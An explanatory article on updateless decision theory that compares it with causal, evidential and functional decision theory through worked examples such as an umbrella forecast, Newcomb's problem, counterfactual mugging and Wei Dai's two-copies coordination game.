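# Updateless decision theory and acting from a single policy

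## Decision problems, policies and the theories compared

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. It holds that an agent should choose one complete plan for responding to everything it might observe, and then follow it. The agent should judge the plan by the probabilities it held before observing anything. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed UDT in 2009. Its two main rivals in decision theory, the study of which option an agent should take given its beliefs and values, are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). The three theories lead to the same action in most everyday choices. They differ mainly when somebody has predicted what the agent will do, but also in problems involving sequences of choices or failures of memory.

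### An umbrella and four policies

A person checks the weather forecast each morning and then either takes an umbrella or leaves it at home. Each morning's choice is a decision point, meaning a single occasion of choice with the information and actions available at that time. The person knows that, on average, 40 of every 100 mornings have a forecast of rain, and it rains on 30 of those. The other 60 have a forecast of dry weather, and it rains on 6 of those.

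Before looking at today's forecast, the person should put the probability of rain at 36 per cent. That figure is part of the person's prior, the probabilities an agent assigns before it takes a given body of evidence into account. When a forecast of rain comes in, the person can update, which means replacing the prior by probabilities conditional on the observation:

P(rain | forecast of rain) = P(rain and forecast of rain) / P(forecast of rain) = 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

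The sum no longer includes the 60 mornings with a dry forecast. After a dry forecast, the same division gives 0.06 / 0.60, or 10 per cent.

The person also needs utilities, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is. Say that a dry walk with free hands is worth 10, a walk with an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, and a soaking is worth 0. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. After a forecast of rain, the expected utility of leaving the umbrella is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5, and the expected utility of taking it is 8. After a dry forecast, the expected utility of leaving it is 0.90 × 10 = 9, and the expected utility of taking it is 8.

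The person could instead have decided the night before by choosing a policy, which assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two forecasts and two possible actions for each, there are four policies, and each has an expected utility under the prior.

| Policy | Forecast of rain | Dry forecast | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the forecast | take | leave | 8.6 |
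| Always take | take | take | 8.0 |
| Never take | leave | leave | 6.4 |
| Defy the forecast | leave | take | 5.8 |

A judgement made under the prior, before any observation, is *ex ante*; a judgement made after the observation is *ex post*. Here the two agree, and it is worth seeing why. The value of a policy is

0.4 × (value of its action after a forecast of rain) + 0.6 × (value of its action after a dry forecast)

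and neither term depends on the action in the other. Whoever makes each term as large as possible has therefore made the whole sum as large as possible. The agreement fails once the outcome after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one.

An updateless agent chooses by the value of policies under the prior, even after observations have come in, while an updateful agent chooses by the value of actions under the updated probabilities. The term "updateless" misleads some people. An updateless person still reads the forecast and acts on it, because the best policy assigns different actions to the two forecasts.

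### Causal and evidential decision theory

Umbrellas do not affect the weather, but many actions do affect the facts that make them wise or foolish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so that he had better not study. His mistake is to ignore that studying raises the probability of passing. The traditional remedy, as Wolfgang Schwarz explains in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to describe the problem with states of the world that are independent of the acts. The other remedy is to let the probabilities vary with the act:

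EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

Here A is an act, S ranges over the possible states, U is utility, and Σ means that the products are added up. The "if" means something different in EDT than in CDT.

In EDT it is ordinary conditional probability:

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The agent asks how likely each state is, given that it performs A. Every correlation between the act and the state counts, whatever its origin. Critics object that this confuses evidence with influence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, but the first toss doesn't cause the second result. In the encyclopedia's words, a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good".

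CDT therefore counts only what the act brings about. David Lewis's version, from 1981, uses dependency hypotheses. Each one, written K, is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now. The formula is

EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

The weights P(K) stay the same whichever act the agent considers, so an act is not rated higher for being evidence of a favourable K. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes another formulation, which draws on Judea Pearl's causal graphs. The agent takes a diagram of what causes what, removes the arrows that lead into its own action, sets that action to the option it is considering and traces the effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these and other versions of CDT give equivalent advice when a case meets their background assumptions.

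### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case on which CDT and EDT disagree, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a clear one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right about 99 per cent of one-boxers and 99 per cent of two-boxers.

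| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under EDT the agent weights each row by the probability of the prediction given the act:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected payoff under EDT. With these payoffs, the two acts tie when the predictor is 50.05 per cent accurate, and EDT favours one-boxing at any higher accuracy.

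A causal decision theorist reasons that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the agent does now can change the probability q that the million is in the opaque box. One-boxing is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. Because two-boxing is better in each column of the table, decision theorists say that it dominates one-boxing.

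The structure does not require a predictor. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) locates it in an "information link" between the agent's action and a hidden state. Two psychological twins playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma are linked in this way. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, a causal reasoner who thinks the twin will cooperate with probability p values cooperation at 2p and defection at 2p + 1, and so defects. Two such reasoners get 1 each, whereas two cooperators would get 2 each.

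The main argument for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem is that one-boxers walk away richer. Causal decision theorists agree that they do, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational. They say the problem rewards irrationality, because a one-boxer who collects the million would have collected $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, and a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have gone home with nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind. They hold this view even when the prediction is certain to be accurate. Some concede that a rational person who expects to meet the problem should cultivate a disposition to one-box, since the predictor will respond to the disposition, but they still consider the act of one-boxing irrational. This is awkward for CDT, because it makes a standing plan rational and each act that carries it out irrational. It is not a contradiction, though, because the disposition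 and the act are different things with different effects.

The smoking lesion problem is a difficulty for EDT. In it, smoking does not cause cancer, but the two are correlated through a common cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the problem payoffs that match Newcomb's, with smoking worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer worth $1,000,000. An evidential reasoner who counts the correlation abstains from smoking to avoid bad news about a condition that abstaining cannot alter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the agent that does best overall one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem, and they argue that neither CDT nor EDT recommends both. Some evidential theorists reply that an agent with enough self-knowledge would not be swayed by the correlation, and the debate continues.

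### Judging acts after the evidence or policies before it

The differences described so far concern how to count the consequences of an action. UDT is first of all a position in a separate dispute, about whether to evaluate options before or after updating on observations, and whether those options should be policies or single actions. CDT and EDT, in their usual forms, are updateful, meaning that at each decision point the agent conditions on what it has observed and then looks for the best action. According to the entry on UDT at LessWrong, the web forum where Dai published the theory, UDT picks the policy that the agent's prior beliefs rank highest, while CDT and EDT pick the best action by its posterior beliefs, the ones that result from updating.

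This difference hardly shows in the standard Newcomb problem, because the agent observes nothing that bears on the contents of the opaque box. It does show when the opaque box is replaced with a transparent one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent who sees the million is choosing between a certain $1,000,000 and a certain $1,001,000. The evidential reasoner already knows what the box contains, so its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes, as the causal reasoner does. EDT counts consequences the same way in both versions of the problem, and its choice changes only because of the observation. The paper puts the expected winnings of either agent at $11,000, since a good predictor will rarely fill the box for someone who reasons this way.

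*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that an agent must make two changes to act as it would ideally have precommitted to act. It must select a decision rule instead of a single decision, and it must stop conditioning on its observations. The first change is not enough on its own. Suppose the agent sees that the second box is full, updates on this, and then ranks whole policies by the updated probabilities. Those probabilities rule out an empty box, so a policy of taking both boxes when the second is full still comes out $1,000 ahead of a policy of leaving the $1,000. For this reason the paper prefers the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

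The same analysis shows that a view about updating does not determine a view about causation. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory has the agent choose as if it were setting the output of every instance of its own decision procedure. In its original form, it combines updatelessness with an unusual notion of causality. Dai's theory is also updateless but treats consequences more as EDT does. One could in principle be updateless and count only ordinary causal effects. So arguments about Newcomb's problem cannot by themselves settle whether to update, and firmly preferring two-boxing is not in itself a reason to reject *ex ante* choice.

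### Where the theory came from

Philosophers studied how plans relate to the acts that carry them out well before anyone used the word "updateless". Some of that work concerns resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to a plan it adopted earlier. Other work concerns what Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls Dynamic Consistency, the thesis that a plan is rational to choose in advance exactly when it is rational to carry out at each step. The *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice began, reproduces a passage that traces UDT's central idea to David Gauthier, who in 1994 advocated making decisions by selecting a global policy. The passage also credits Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who applied the idea to an infinite decision problem in 2004, and Meacham, who proposed a procedure similar to Dai's in 2010.

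Dai came to the subject differently. He posted related ideas to a mailing list in 1999 and 2006, and later described the 2006 message as a "proto-UDT". On 19 March 2009 Vladimir Nesov published *Counterfactual Mugging*, a thought experiment in which paying $100 looks like a good policy before a coin toss but a bad act after it. Nesov may not have been the first to think of such a case, since a comment on his post points to a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran on similar ideas of Joshua Von Korff's.

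Dai's own post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, followed on 13 August 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky had been discussing an unpublished "timeless decision theory" on the forum. Dai saw little hope that it would appear soon, so he tried to combine the ideas in circulation with some of his own into something "hopefully not so paradox-prone". He asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm and work out what they should return for each input. The post contains no explicit Bayesian updating step, and the name "updateless decision theory" came later.

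The 2009 version, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a response to each input separately. Dai found that these separate choices could fail to coordinate, and in February 2010 he published a repair in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*. The repaired version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs at once. Neither post was a formal paper. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) later set out both versions in mathematical notation, with almost all of the motivation removed.

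## What updateless decision theory asks of an agent

Both versions of UDT are easiest to define as changes to the formula for EDT. Let o be what the agent observes and a an action, and write E[U | ...] for expected utility given whatever stands after the bar. An evidential reasoner who has observed o picks the action that maximises

E[U | o, a]

UDT 1.0, as the LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains, drops the observation. The agent still knows what it has seen and still needs a response to it, but it picks the a that maximises

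E[U | my response to o is a]

This expectation covers everything the prior allows, including cases in which the agent observes something other than o. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies instead of single responses. The agent picks the policy π that maximises

E[U | π]

and then performs π(o), the action that π assigns to o.

### What dropping the observation changes

Let r stand for "my response to o is a". The quantity that UDT 1.0 maximises splits into a part where the agent observes o and a part where it does not:

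E[U | r] = P(o | r) × E[U | o, a] + P(not o | r) × E[U | not o, r]

EDT ranks actions by E[U | o, a] alone. The two theories give the same ranking if nothing else on the right-hand side depends on the action.

In the umbrella case, the forecast is for rain on 40 per cent of mornings whatever the person does about it, and a morning with a dry forecast is worth 9 to someone who then leaves the umbrella at home. The policy of taking the umbrella when rain is forecast is therefore worth 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 9 = 8.6, and the policy of leaving it is worth 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 9 = 6.4. An agent using EDT compares 8 with 2.5 and also takes the umbrella.

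In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, how an agent would respond to seeing the million changes the probability of seeing it. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when it sees the million will see the million 99 per cent of the time, and can still take the $1,000 if the other box is empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives the expected winnings of this response as 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with $11,000 for taking both boxes, as EDT does.

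In Nesov's counterfactual mugging, a coin toss fixes the probability of the observation, but E[U | not o, r] varies with r, because what the agent receives after one result depends on what it would do after the other.

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, describes the class of problems in which updating does no harm. If an agent forgets nothing, and nothing in its environment responds to its strategy except through its actions, it can update and still solve the whole problem by working backwards from the last choice. Updating can do harm when the agent forgets, or when something else can detect its strategy before the agent carries it out.

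### The algorithm step by step

McAllister turns these formulas into a procedure. Whoever builds the agent has to supply:

- the set of inputs X that the agent might receive (in Dai's post, an input is a string of bits that holds all the agent's memories and sensory data);
- the set of outputs Y that it might return;
- a sequence of programs whose running the agent cares about, where a program can be a model of an entire universe with the agent inside it;
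- the execution histories that each program might have, meaning complete records of how it could run;
- a utility function U(H), where H is a list that contains one history for each program;
- a "mathematical intuition" M, which gives the probability M(X, Y, H) that the programs would run as H describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X.

For any given X and Y, the values of M add up to 1. On receiving X, a UDT 1.0 algorithm computes

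EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, H) × U(H)

for every output Y, adding over all the lists H, and returns the output with the highest total.

UDT 1.1 needs one more ingredient, a set of mappings f from inputs to outputs that the algorithm might, for all it knows, be implementing. Each mapping is a policy. The mathematical intuition now takes the form M(f, H), and the algorithm goes through three steps:

1. For every f, compute EU(f) = Σ M(f, H) × U(H).
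2. Store the mapping with the highest total, f*.
3. When an input X arrives, return f*(X).

The input plays no part until the last step. An algorithm that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

In the umbrella example, the procedure needs only one program, a morning, so each list H contains a single history. Four histories have nonzero probability under the policy of following the forecast.

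| History | M(f, H) | U(H) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain, umbrella taken, rain | 0.30 | 8 | 2.4 |
| Forecast of rain, umbrella taken, no rain | 0.10 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Dry forecast, umbrella left, rain | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry forecast, umbrella left, no rain | 0.54 | 10 | 5.4 |

The products add up to 8.6, the highest total of the four policies, so the algorithm stores "follow the forecast" and only then reads the forecast.

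A UDT 1.0 algorithm that has just received a forecast of rain compares two outputs instead of four policies. But M also covers mornings with a dry forecast, so the algorithm must predict what it would do on those. If it predicts that it would leave the umbrella then, taking it now scores 8.6 and leaving it scores 6.4. If it predicts that it would take the umbrella then, the scores are 8.0 and 5.8. Taking it now is better by 2.2 either way, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the choice here. A wrong prediction can lead to a worse choice when the payoff depends on how the two responses combine. UDT 1.1 doesn't need to predict its other responses, because each policy specifies a response to every input, but it has far more options to compare. With two outputs and ten inputs, there are 1,024 policies. Dai presented even UDT 1.0 as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected a real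 system to use a cleverer method.

Most of the difficulty lies in M, because the algorithm has to form beliefs about what would follow from outputs it is not going to return. Dai left this problem open, so UDT specifies the sum to maximise but not how to obtain one of its main quantities. The problem is one of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts that follow from what a reasoner already knows but that the reasoner has not worked out. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai called maximising expected utility under such uncertainty "a temporary placeholder". McAllister adds that M does not strictly need full access to the programs' source code, as long as it has enough information to assign the probabilities.

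The list of ingredients has no separate entry for the prior. Dai explains that if the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility function for each can represent them:

U(H) = Σ pr(i) × u(i, H)

Here pr(i) is the prior probability of program i, and u(i, H) is the utility of the history that H gives it. Neither algorithm revises pr(i) when an input arrives, which makes the theory updateless. Some programs never pass X to the algorithm and run the same way whatever it returns on X. They add the same amount to the score of every output, so the agent can leave them out of the calculation. Dai points out that the agent does not have to set their probabilities to zero and rescale the rest.

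### Two independent choices

The definitions so far follow EDT and count every correlation between a policy and its results, but an updateless agent could instead count only what the policy causes, as CDT does. If we leave functional decision theory aside for now, the classification in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* yields four theories.

| | Counts consequences evidentially | Counts consequences causally |
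|---|---|---|
| Updateful | EDT: maximise E[U ∣ o, a] | CDT: maximise E[U ∣ o, do(a)] |
| Updateless | Updateless EDT: maximise E[U ∣ π] | Updateless CDT: maximise E[U ∣ do(π)] |

The symbol "do" marks an intervention on a variable in one of Pearl's causal graphs. In Newcomb's problem, an intervention on the action alone gives no information about the prediction. The paper adds a node for the agent's decision rule to the causal graph, which moves the intervention from the action to the policy. The prediction depends on that rule, so changing the rule changes both the prediction and the action.

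Updateless CDT therefore one-boxes, even in the original problem where the box is opaque. This may look odd for a theory that counts only causal effects, and it depends on treating the policy as already in place when the predictor examined the agent. A causal decision theorist could reply that the agent chooses its policy only now, after the predictor has left, so the choice cannot affect the prediction. On that view, an agent could refuse to update and still take both boxes. The paper's version avoids this result by placing the intervention before the prediction.

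### Functional decision theory and Dai's conditionals

Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that other systems can compute too. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. A good predictor's model of the agent depends on the agent's decision function in this way. The lesion in the smoking problem does not, because it does not model the agent's decision. FDT can therefore recommend both one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the smoking problem.

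In the mechanised-graph analysis, FDT and updateless CDT use the same formula, E[U | do(π)], but apply it to different models. Suppose the agent and its twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma run identical source code. Under the ordinary physical notion of causation, an intervention on the agent's policy changes only what the agent's copy of the code compiles into. Under the logical notion that FDT uses, the intervention changes what every copy compiles into, so it changes the twin's policy too. The two notions give the same model in both versions of Newcomb's problem, so updateless CDT and FDT agree there.

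| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent version | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| FDT with updating | one-box | two-box | cooperate |

The changes in the transparent column come from updating, and those in the last column come from how the theory counts consequences. The twin problem involves no observation, so updating makes no difference there.

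FDT has a practical weakness that the other theories do not share. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an agent would discover the effects of a logical intervention, because no formal theory of logical causation exists. An evidential reasoner, by contrast, can estimate the probabilities it needs by watching similar agents face the same problem. A causal reasoner can assign actions to such agents at random, and an updateless causal reasoner can assign them decision rules. The paper suggests updateless EDT as a probably adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to diverge only on problems that philosophers consider questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

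In Dai's theory, a choice can also have consequences that it does not physically cause, but he arrived at them without causal graphs. He asks what follows if the agent's algorithm S returns Y instead of Z on input X. Any program that calls S on X receives Y, and so does any program that calls a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. Dai calls these the logical consequences of the choice and represents them with a probability distribution for each possible output. *Updateless Decision Theory* quotes Nate Soares, who says that Dai does not endorse FDT's reasoning with causal graphs and is holding out for "evidential-style conditioning on a logically uncertain distribution".

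That would make UDT an evidential theory, as do the formulas at the start of this section. The smoking lesion problem complicates this classification. If the agent conditions on its policy, and that policy is correlated with the lesion, it seems the agent should abstain. AlephNeil argues that UDT nevertheless recommends smoking. The lesion could influence the choice only if it had already written part of the agent's source code, and UDT has the agent choose as though it were writing that code from scratch. One reader who otherwise admired the post replied that this reframing "seems like cheating". The objection has some force, since the correlation was part of the problem as stated. The mechanised-graph paper also treats UDT as disagreeing with updateless EDT on this case, and prefers to classify UDT with FDT. It concedes that the comparison is hard while neither theory has a full formal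 definition.

FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, also differs from UDT 1.1 by selecting an output for the current observation. This makes it closer to UDT 1.0, although they prefer a formalisation that compares whole policies.

### What the requirement does not include

As the umbrella case showed, a single policy can still respond to evidence. In Dai's example of an urn of five red and five white balls, the best policy matches ordinary updating exactly. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, and it wants the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might appear.

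The best policy is to state the proportion of red among the balls that remain. An agent that follows it says 5/10 before the first draw, 4/9 if that ball is red, and 3/8 if the next one is red too. These are exactly the probabilities that a Bayesian would reach by updating, although the agent can settle the whole policy before it sees a ball. A prediction made after a particular run of colours affects the score only in the orders that begin with that run. If a fraction q of those orders continue with red, stating the probability p earns on average

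q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)

and this is highest when p equals q. The evidence has its usual effect because nothing outside those orders depends on the response.

A UDT agent must give the same response whenever it receives the same input, because its policy is a function. To vary its behaviour, it needs either a different input, such as the result of a private coin toss, or a policy that assigns probabilities to actions.

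The theory also doesn't require an earlier commitment. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes an agent that faces two transparent boxes without having promised anything. The agent realises that it would have liked to commit to leaving the $1,000, and leaves it for that reason. If the predictor foresaw this reasoning, the agent does as well as one that had bound itself. In general, a UDT agent acts as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make, even if it didn't think of them all in advance. McAllister's procedure shows how this is possible. The calculation that selects f* does not use the input, so it gives the same answer whether the agent performs it years earlier or on the spot.

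### The agent's reason for acting

Someone who builds an agent and receives whatever utility it earns has a clear reason to want it to follow UDT. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails it asks the agent for $100, and after heads it pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after tails. A builder who does not know how the coin will land should want an agent that pays. Once the coin has landed tails, though, the agent knows that paying will cost it $100 and gain it nothing, and it is less obvious why it should pay.

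The usual answer is that the agent cares about every possible world in proportion to its prior probability, and that learning which world is actual does not make it care more about that one. The formula for U(H) suggests this reading because pr(i) is a fixed weight on what happens in each world. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 post by the LessWrong user cousin_it, puts the idea as "You're all your copies at once". The decision to pay affects both the heads world and the tails world, which have equal weight, and the gain in one is larger than the loss in the other.

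Some defenders support this reading with metaphysics. AlephNeil traces UDT to the view that all outcomes of a random event occur in parallel universes, and that there is no objective present moment or persisting self. Dai proposed that a general decision theory should by default assume Max Tegmark's "Level IV multiverse", in which every mathematical structure exists physically. If the heads world is as real as this one, paying $100 to benefit it is no stranger than paying to help someone far away. The reading is harder to accept for someone who thinks only one world is actual, because the agent would have to go on caring just as much about something it knows never happened.

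McAllister has proposed an alternative that leaves the formalism unchanged. On his reading, the agent cares only about the actual world, and only about whether its act there maximises a fixed function for evaluating acts. The agent is then a kind of deontologist, someone who judges an act by whether it conforms to a standard of right action rather than by its results. The calculation still includes heads and tails, but the numbers attached to them are part of this standard and no longer express beliefs about what might be the case. An agent that pays the $100 has done the right thing in the actual world, which is all it wanted, so it doesn't need to take comfort in money it won in some other world. McAllister concludes that nobody can truly mug such an agent, because it never gives up anything it values, even when it loses money.

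He offered this as a way to make sense of the agent, similar to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we interpret a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and aims. After criticism from Nesov, he restricted the proposal to agents whose utility function has the weighted form given above, because Dai's formalism also allows utility functions that do not split into separate worlds.

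Commenters objected that any agent fits the description. An algorithm that adds one to its input does the right thing, by its own standard, when it returns the input plus one, and so does an agent that always takes the first option offered. One defender replied that a concern with rightness alone does distinguish some agents from others, because a follower of Kant has it and a follower of John Stuart Mill, who judged acts by their effects, does not. But one can call an updateful algorithm's output "right" as easily as an updateless one's, so the label cannot explain why an agent should be updateless. The objection succeeds against McAllister's reading as a justification of UDT, but not against his narrower point that an agent can follow UDT without believing in other worlds or caring about them.

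*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the agent pays out of something like cooperation with its past self, and that this consideration lies outside decision theory proper. The recommendations stay the same, but they no longer compete with CDT's account of which act has the best effects. The post quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that much of the disagreement between academic decision theorists and LessWrong is about what words like "right" mean. This account fits an agent that once held the prior in question and would have wanted to commit itself, but it fits less well when the agent's prior came from its builder and the agent never had an earlier self to cooperate with.

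Several authors have drawn the comparison with Kant that McAllister's talk of deontology suggests. Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on maxims they could will to become universal laws. Tomasik, in *Interpreting the Categorical Imperative*, adapts it to Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, so that the agent chooses the output it could will for every instance of its own algorithm. Replacing the maxim with an algorithm helps with the old problem of identifying the maxim a person is acting on, although it can be hard to say which algorithm a person is running. The likeness is limited, because Kant's law applies to all rational beings, whereas the adapted rule covers only those who reason as the agent does. Tomasik also includes a reader's correction that for Kant an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the sake of duty, whatever its results, while an updateless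 agent selects its policy entirely by expected results.

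## When separate choices fall short of the best policy

UDT 1.0, UDT 1.1 and an agent that updates all choose the same actions in the umbrella problem. The same is true of many other problems, and comparing whole policies for all of them would waste effort. Dai designed UDT 1.1 for problems where responses that look best one at a time combine into a policy that nobody would choose.

### When case-by-case choice is harmless

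Suppose that a problem meets three conditions:

- each observation o has the same probability under every policy;
- the payoff after o depends, chance aside, only on π(o), the agent's response to o;
- every possible history contains exactly one observation, and contains it once.

The expected utility of a policy is then

EU(π) = Σ P(o) × E[U | o, π(o)]

where the sum runs over all the observations that the agent might make. As in the umbrella case, each response appears in only one term, so the agent can find the best policy by maximising the terms separately. Updating does no harm either. The updateful agent leaves out the factor P(o), but multiplying every option by the same positive number does not change their order.

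With 30 possible observations and two actions, the agent then makes 30 comparisons instead of searching through more than a billion policies.

Each of the three conditions can fail:

- The payoff after one observation can depend on the response to another. In counterfactual mugging, the prize after heads depends on what the agent would do after tails.
- The probability of an observation can depend on the policy. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an agent is likely to see the million only if it would then leave the $1,000.
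- The same observation can occur more than once in a history, because the agent forgets the earlier occasion or because several copies of it see the same thing. One response then affects the outcome more than once.

Any of these failures can make updating lead to worse results, but the agent doesn't always need to compare whole policies to avoid them. An agent using UDT 1.0 already takes into account the prize after heads and the chance of seeing the million. It can still choose badly when, unlike in the umbrella case, the better response to one observation depends on its response to another, because it then has to know that other response to choose well.

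Payoffs can easily have this feature once predictors are involved. Suppose a predictor works out how an agent would respond to four different observations, with two possible actions for each. There are 16 policies, and the predictor can attach any payoff to each. If every response added its own amount to the total, five numbers would describe the whole scheme: the payoff of one policy and the effect of changing each of its four responses. Most schemes are not so simple. In an extreme case, the predictor pays only for one particular policy. Eleven of the other policies differ from it in two or more responses, and an agent that starts from one of those gains nothing by changing a single response.

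### Two copies and two letters

Dai's example in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)* has only two possible observations. An experimenter makes two copies of an agent, tells one that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2, and asks each to choose A or B. The copies cannot communicate. Each gets $10 if their letters differ and nothing if they match. Both copies run the same algorithm and want to maximize the total winnings, so they differ only in their numbers.

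| Policy | Copy 1 answers | Copy 2 answers | Total winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $20 |
| BA | B | A | $20 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

Two of the four policies win, but UDT 1.0 can fail to choose one because it considers one input at a time. Let p be the probability copy 1 assigns to copy 2 answering B. For copy 1, answering A is then worth $20p, and answering B is worth $20(1 − p). The problem gives copy 1 no reason to expect one letter over the other from copy 2, so p is 1/2 and both answers are worth $10. Copy 2 does the same calculation and reaches the same tie. If the algorithm breaks ties alphabetically, both copies answer A and win nothing.

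Changing what the copies believe about each other may not help. Copy 1 knows that copy 2 runs the same algorithm, so it might expect their answers to match whatever it does. It then expects to win nothing with either answer, so the two are still tied. If the algorithm instead starts out expecting copies to usually answer A, copy 1 prefers B, but copy 2 has the same expectation and also answers B. The copies do better if each breaks ties by tossing its own coin. Their letters then differ half the time, and they win $10 on average, half of what either winning policy guarantees.

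An agent using UDT 1.1 compares the four policies in the table. AB and BA tie at $20, so it picks AB, which comes first alphabetically. Each copy then looks up its number in that policy, so copy 1 answers A and copy 2 answers B. The copies get $20 by applying the alphabetical rule to policies, although the same rule fails when they apply it to individual letters.

Before he found this case, Dai assumed that UDT 1.0's separate choices would produce the best overall strategy, because the algorithm accounts for logical correlations between its instances. That works when the instances need to do the same thing, but here they need to act differently, and knowing that they think alike doesn't help them settle which one does what.

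The numbers are essential to UDT 1.1's success, because a policy can assign different actions only to different inputs. Schwarz's *A puzzle for causal decision theory* describes a game in which two players get 2 each if they choose different options, 1 each if both choose option 2, and nothing if both choose option 1. The players know that they are perfect duplicates in duplicate environments in a deterministic universe, so they can be certain of choosing alike. An updateless agent here has one input and two policies, and the better policy is to choose option 2, which gets each player 1. If the players had independent random devices, each could choose option 1 with probability 1/3 and get 4/3 on average. That is the highest average possible when both use the same probability, and they would need different inputs to reach 2.

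### Building the answer into the agent's beliefs

UDT 1.0 leaves the agent's beliefs about the other copy to the mathematical intuition M, so it is possible to build a UDT 1.0 agent that wins Dai's game. Write M in McAllister's notation, give each history the name of the policy that produces it, and set

M(1, A, AB) = 1
M(1, B, BB) = 1
M(2, A, AA) = 1
M(2, B, AB) = 1

with every other value at 0. Copy 1 is certain that A would bring in $20 and B nothing, so it answers A. Copy 2 is certain of the reverse, so it answers B.

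An obvious objection is that the builder has written the solution into the agent. By choosing M, a builder could make a UDT 1.0 agent do anything, including the worst thing available. A better defence puts conditions on M that don't specify which answers win. M must assign probability 1 to a single history for each output. The agent must receive the utility it expects. And the history M predicts for any other output must be the one that would have occurred if that output alone had been different. In Dai's game, only two intuitions meet these conditions, the one above and its mirror image with the letters exchanged, and both win.

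This narrows the options without assuming the answer, but the builder still faces a tie between two intuitions, with no grounds in the problem for being certain of either. A builder who picks one anyway has in effect chosen AB or BA for both copies in advance, which UDT 1.1 does explicitly.

### Breaking a tie once or twice

UDT 1.1's choice between AB and BA is just as arbitrary, but this does no harm because both copies run the same search and break the tie by the same rule, so they choose the same policy. Similarly, it makes little difference whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everyone there drives on the same side.

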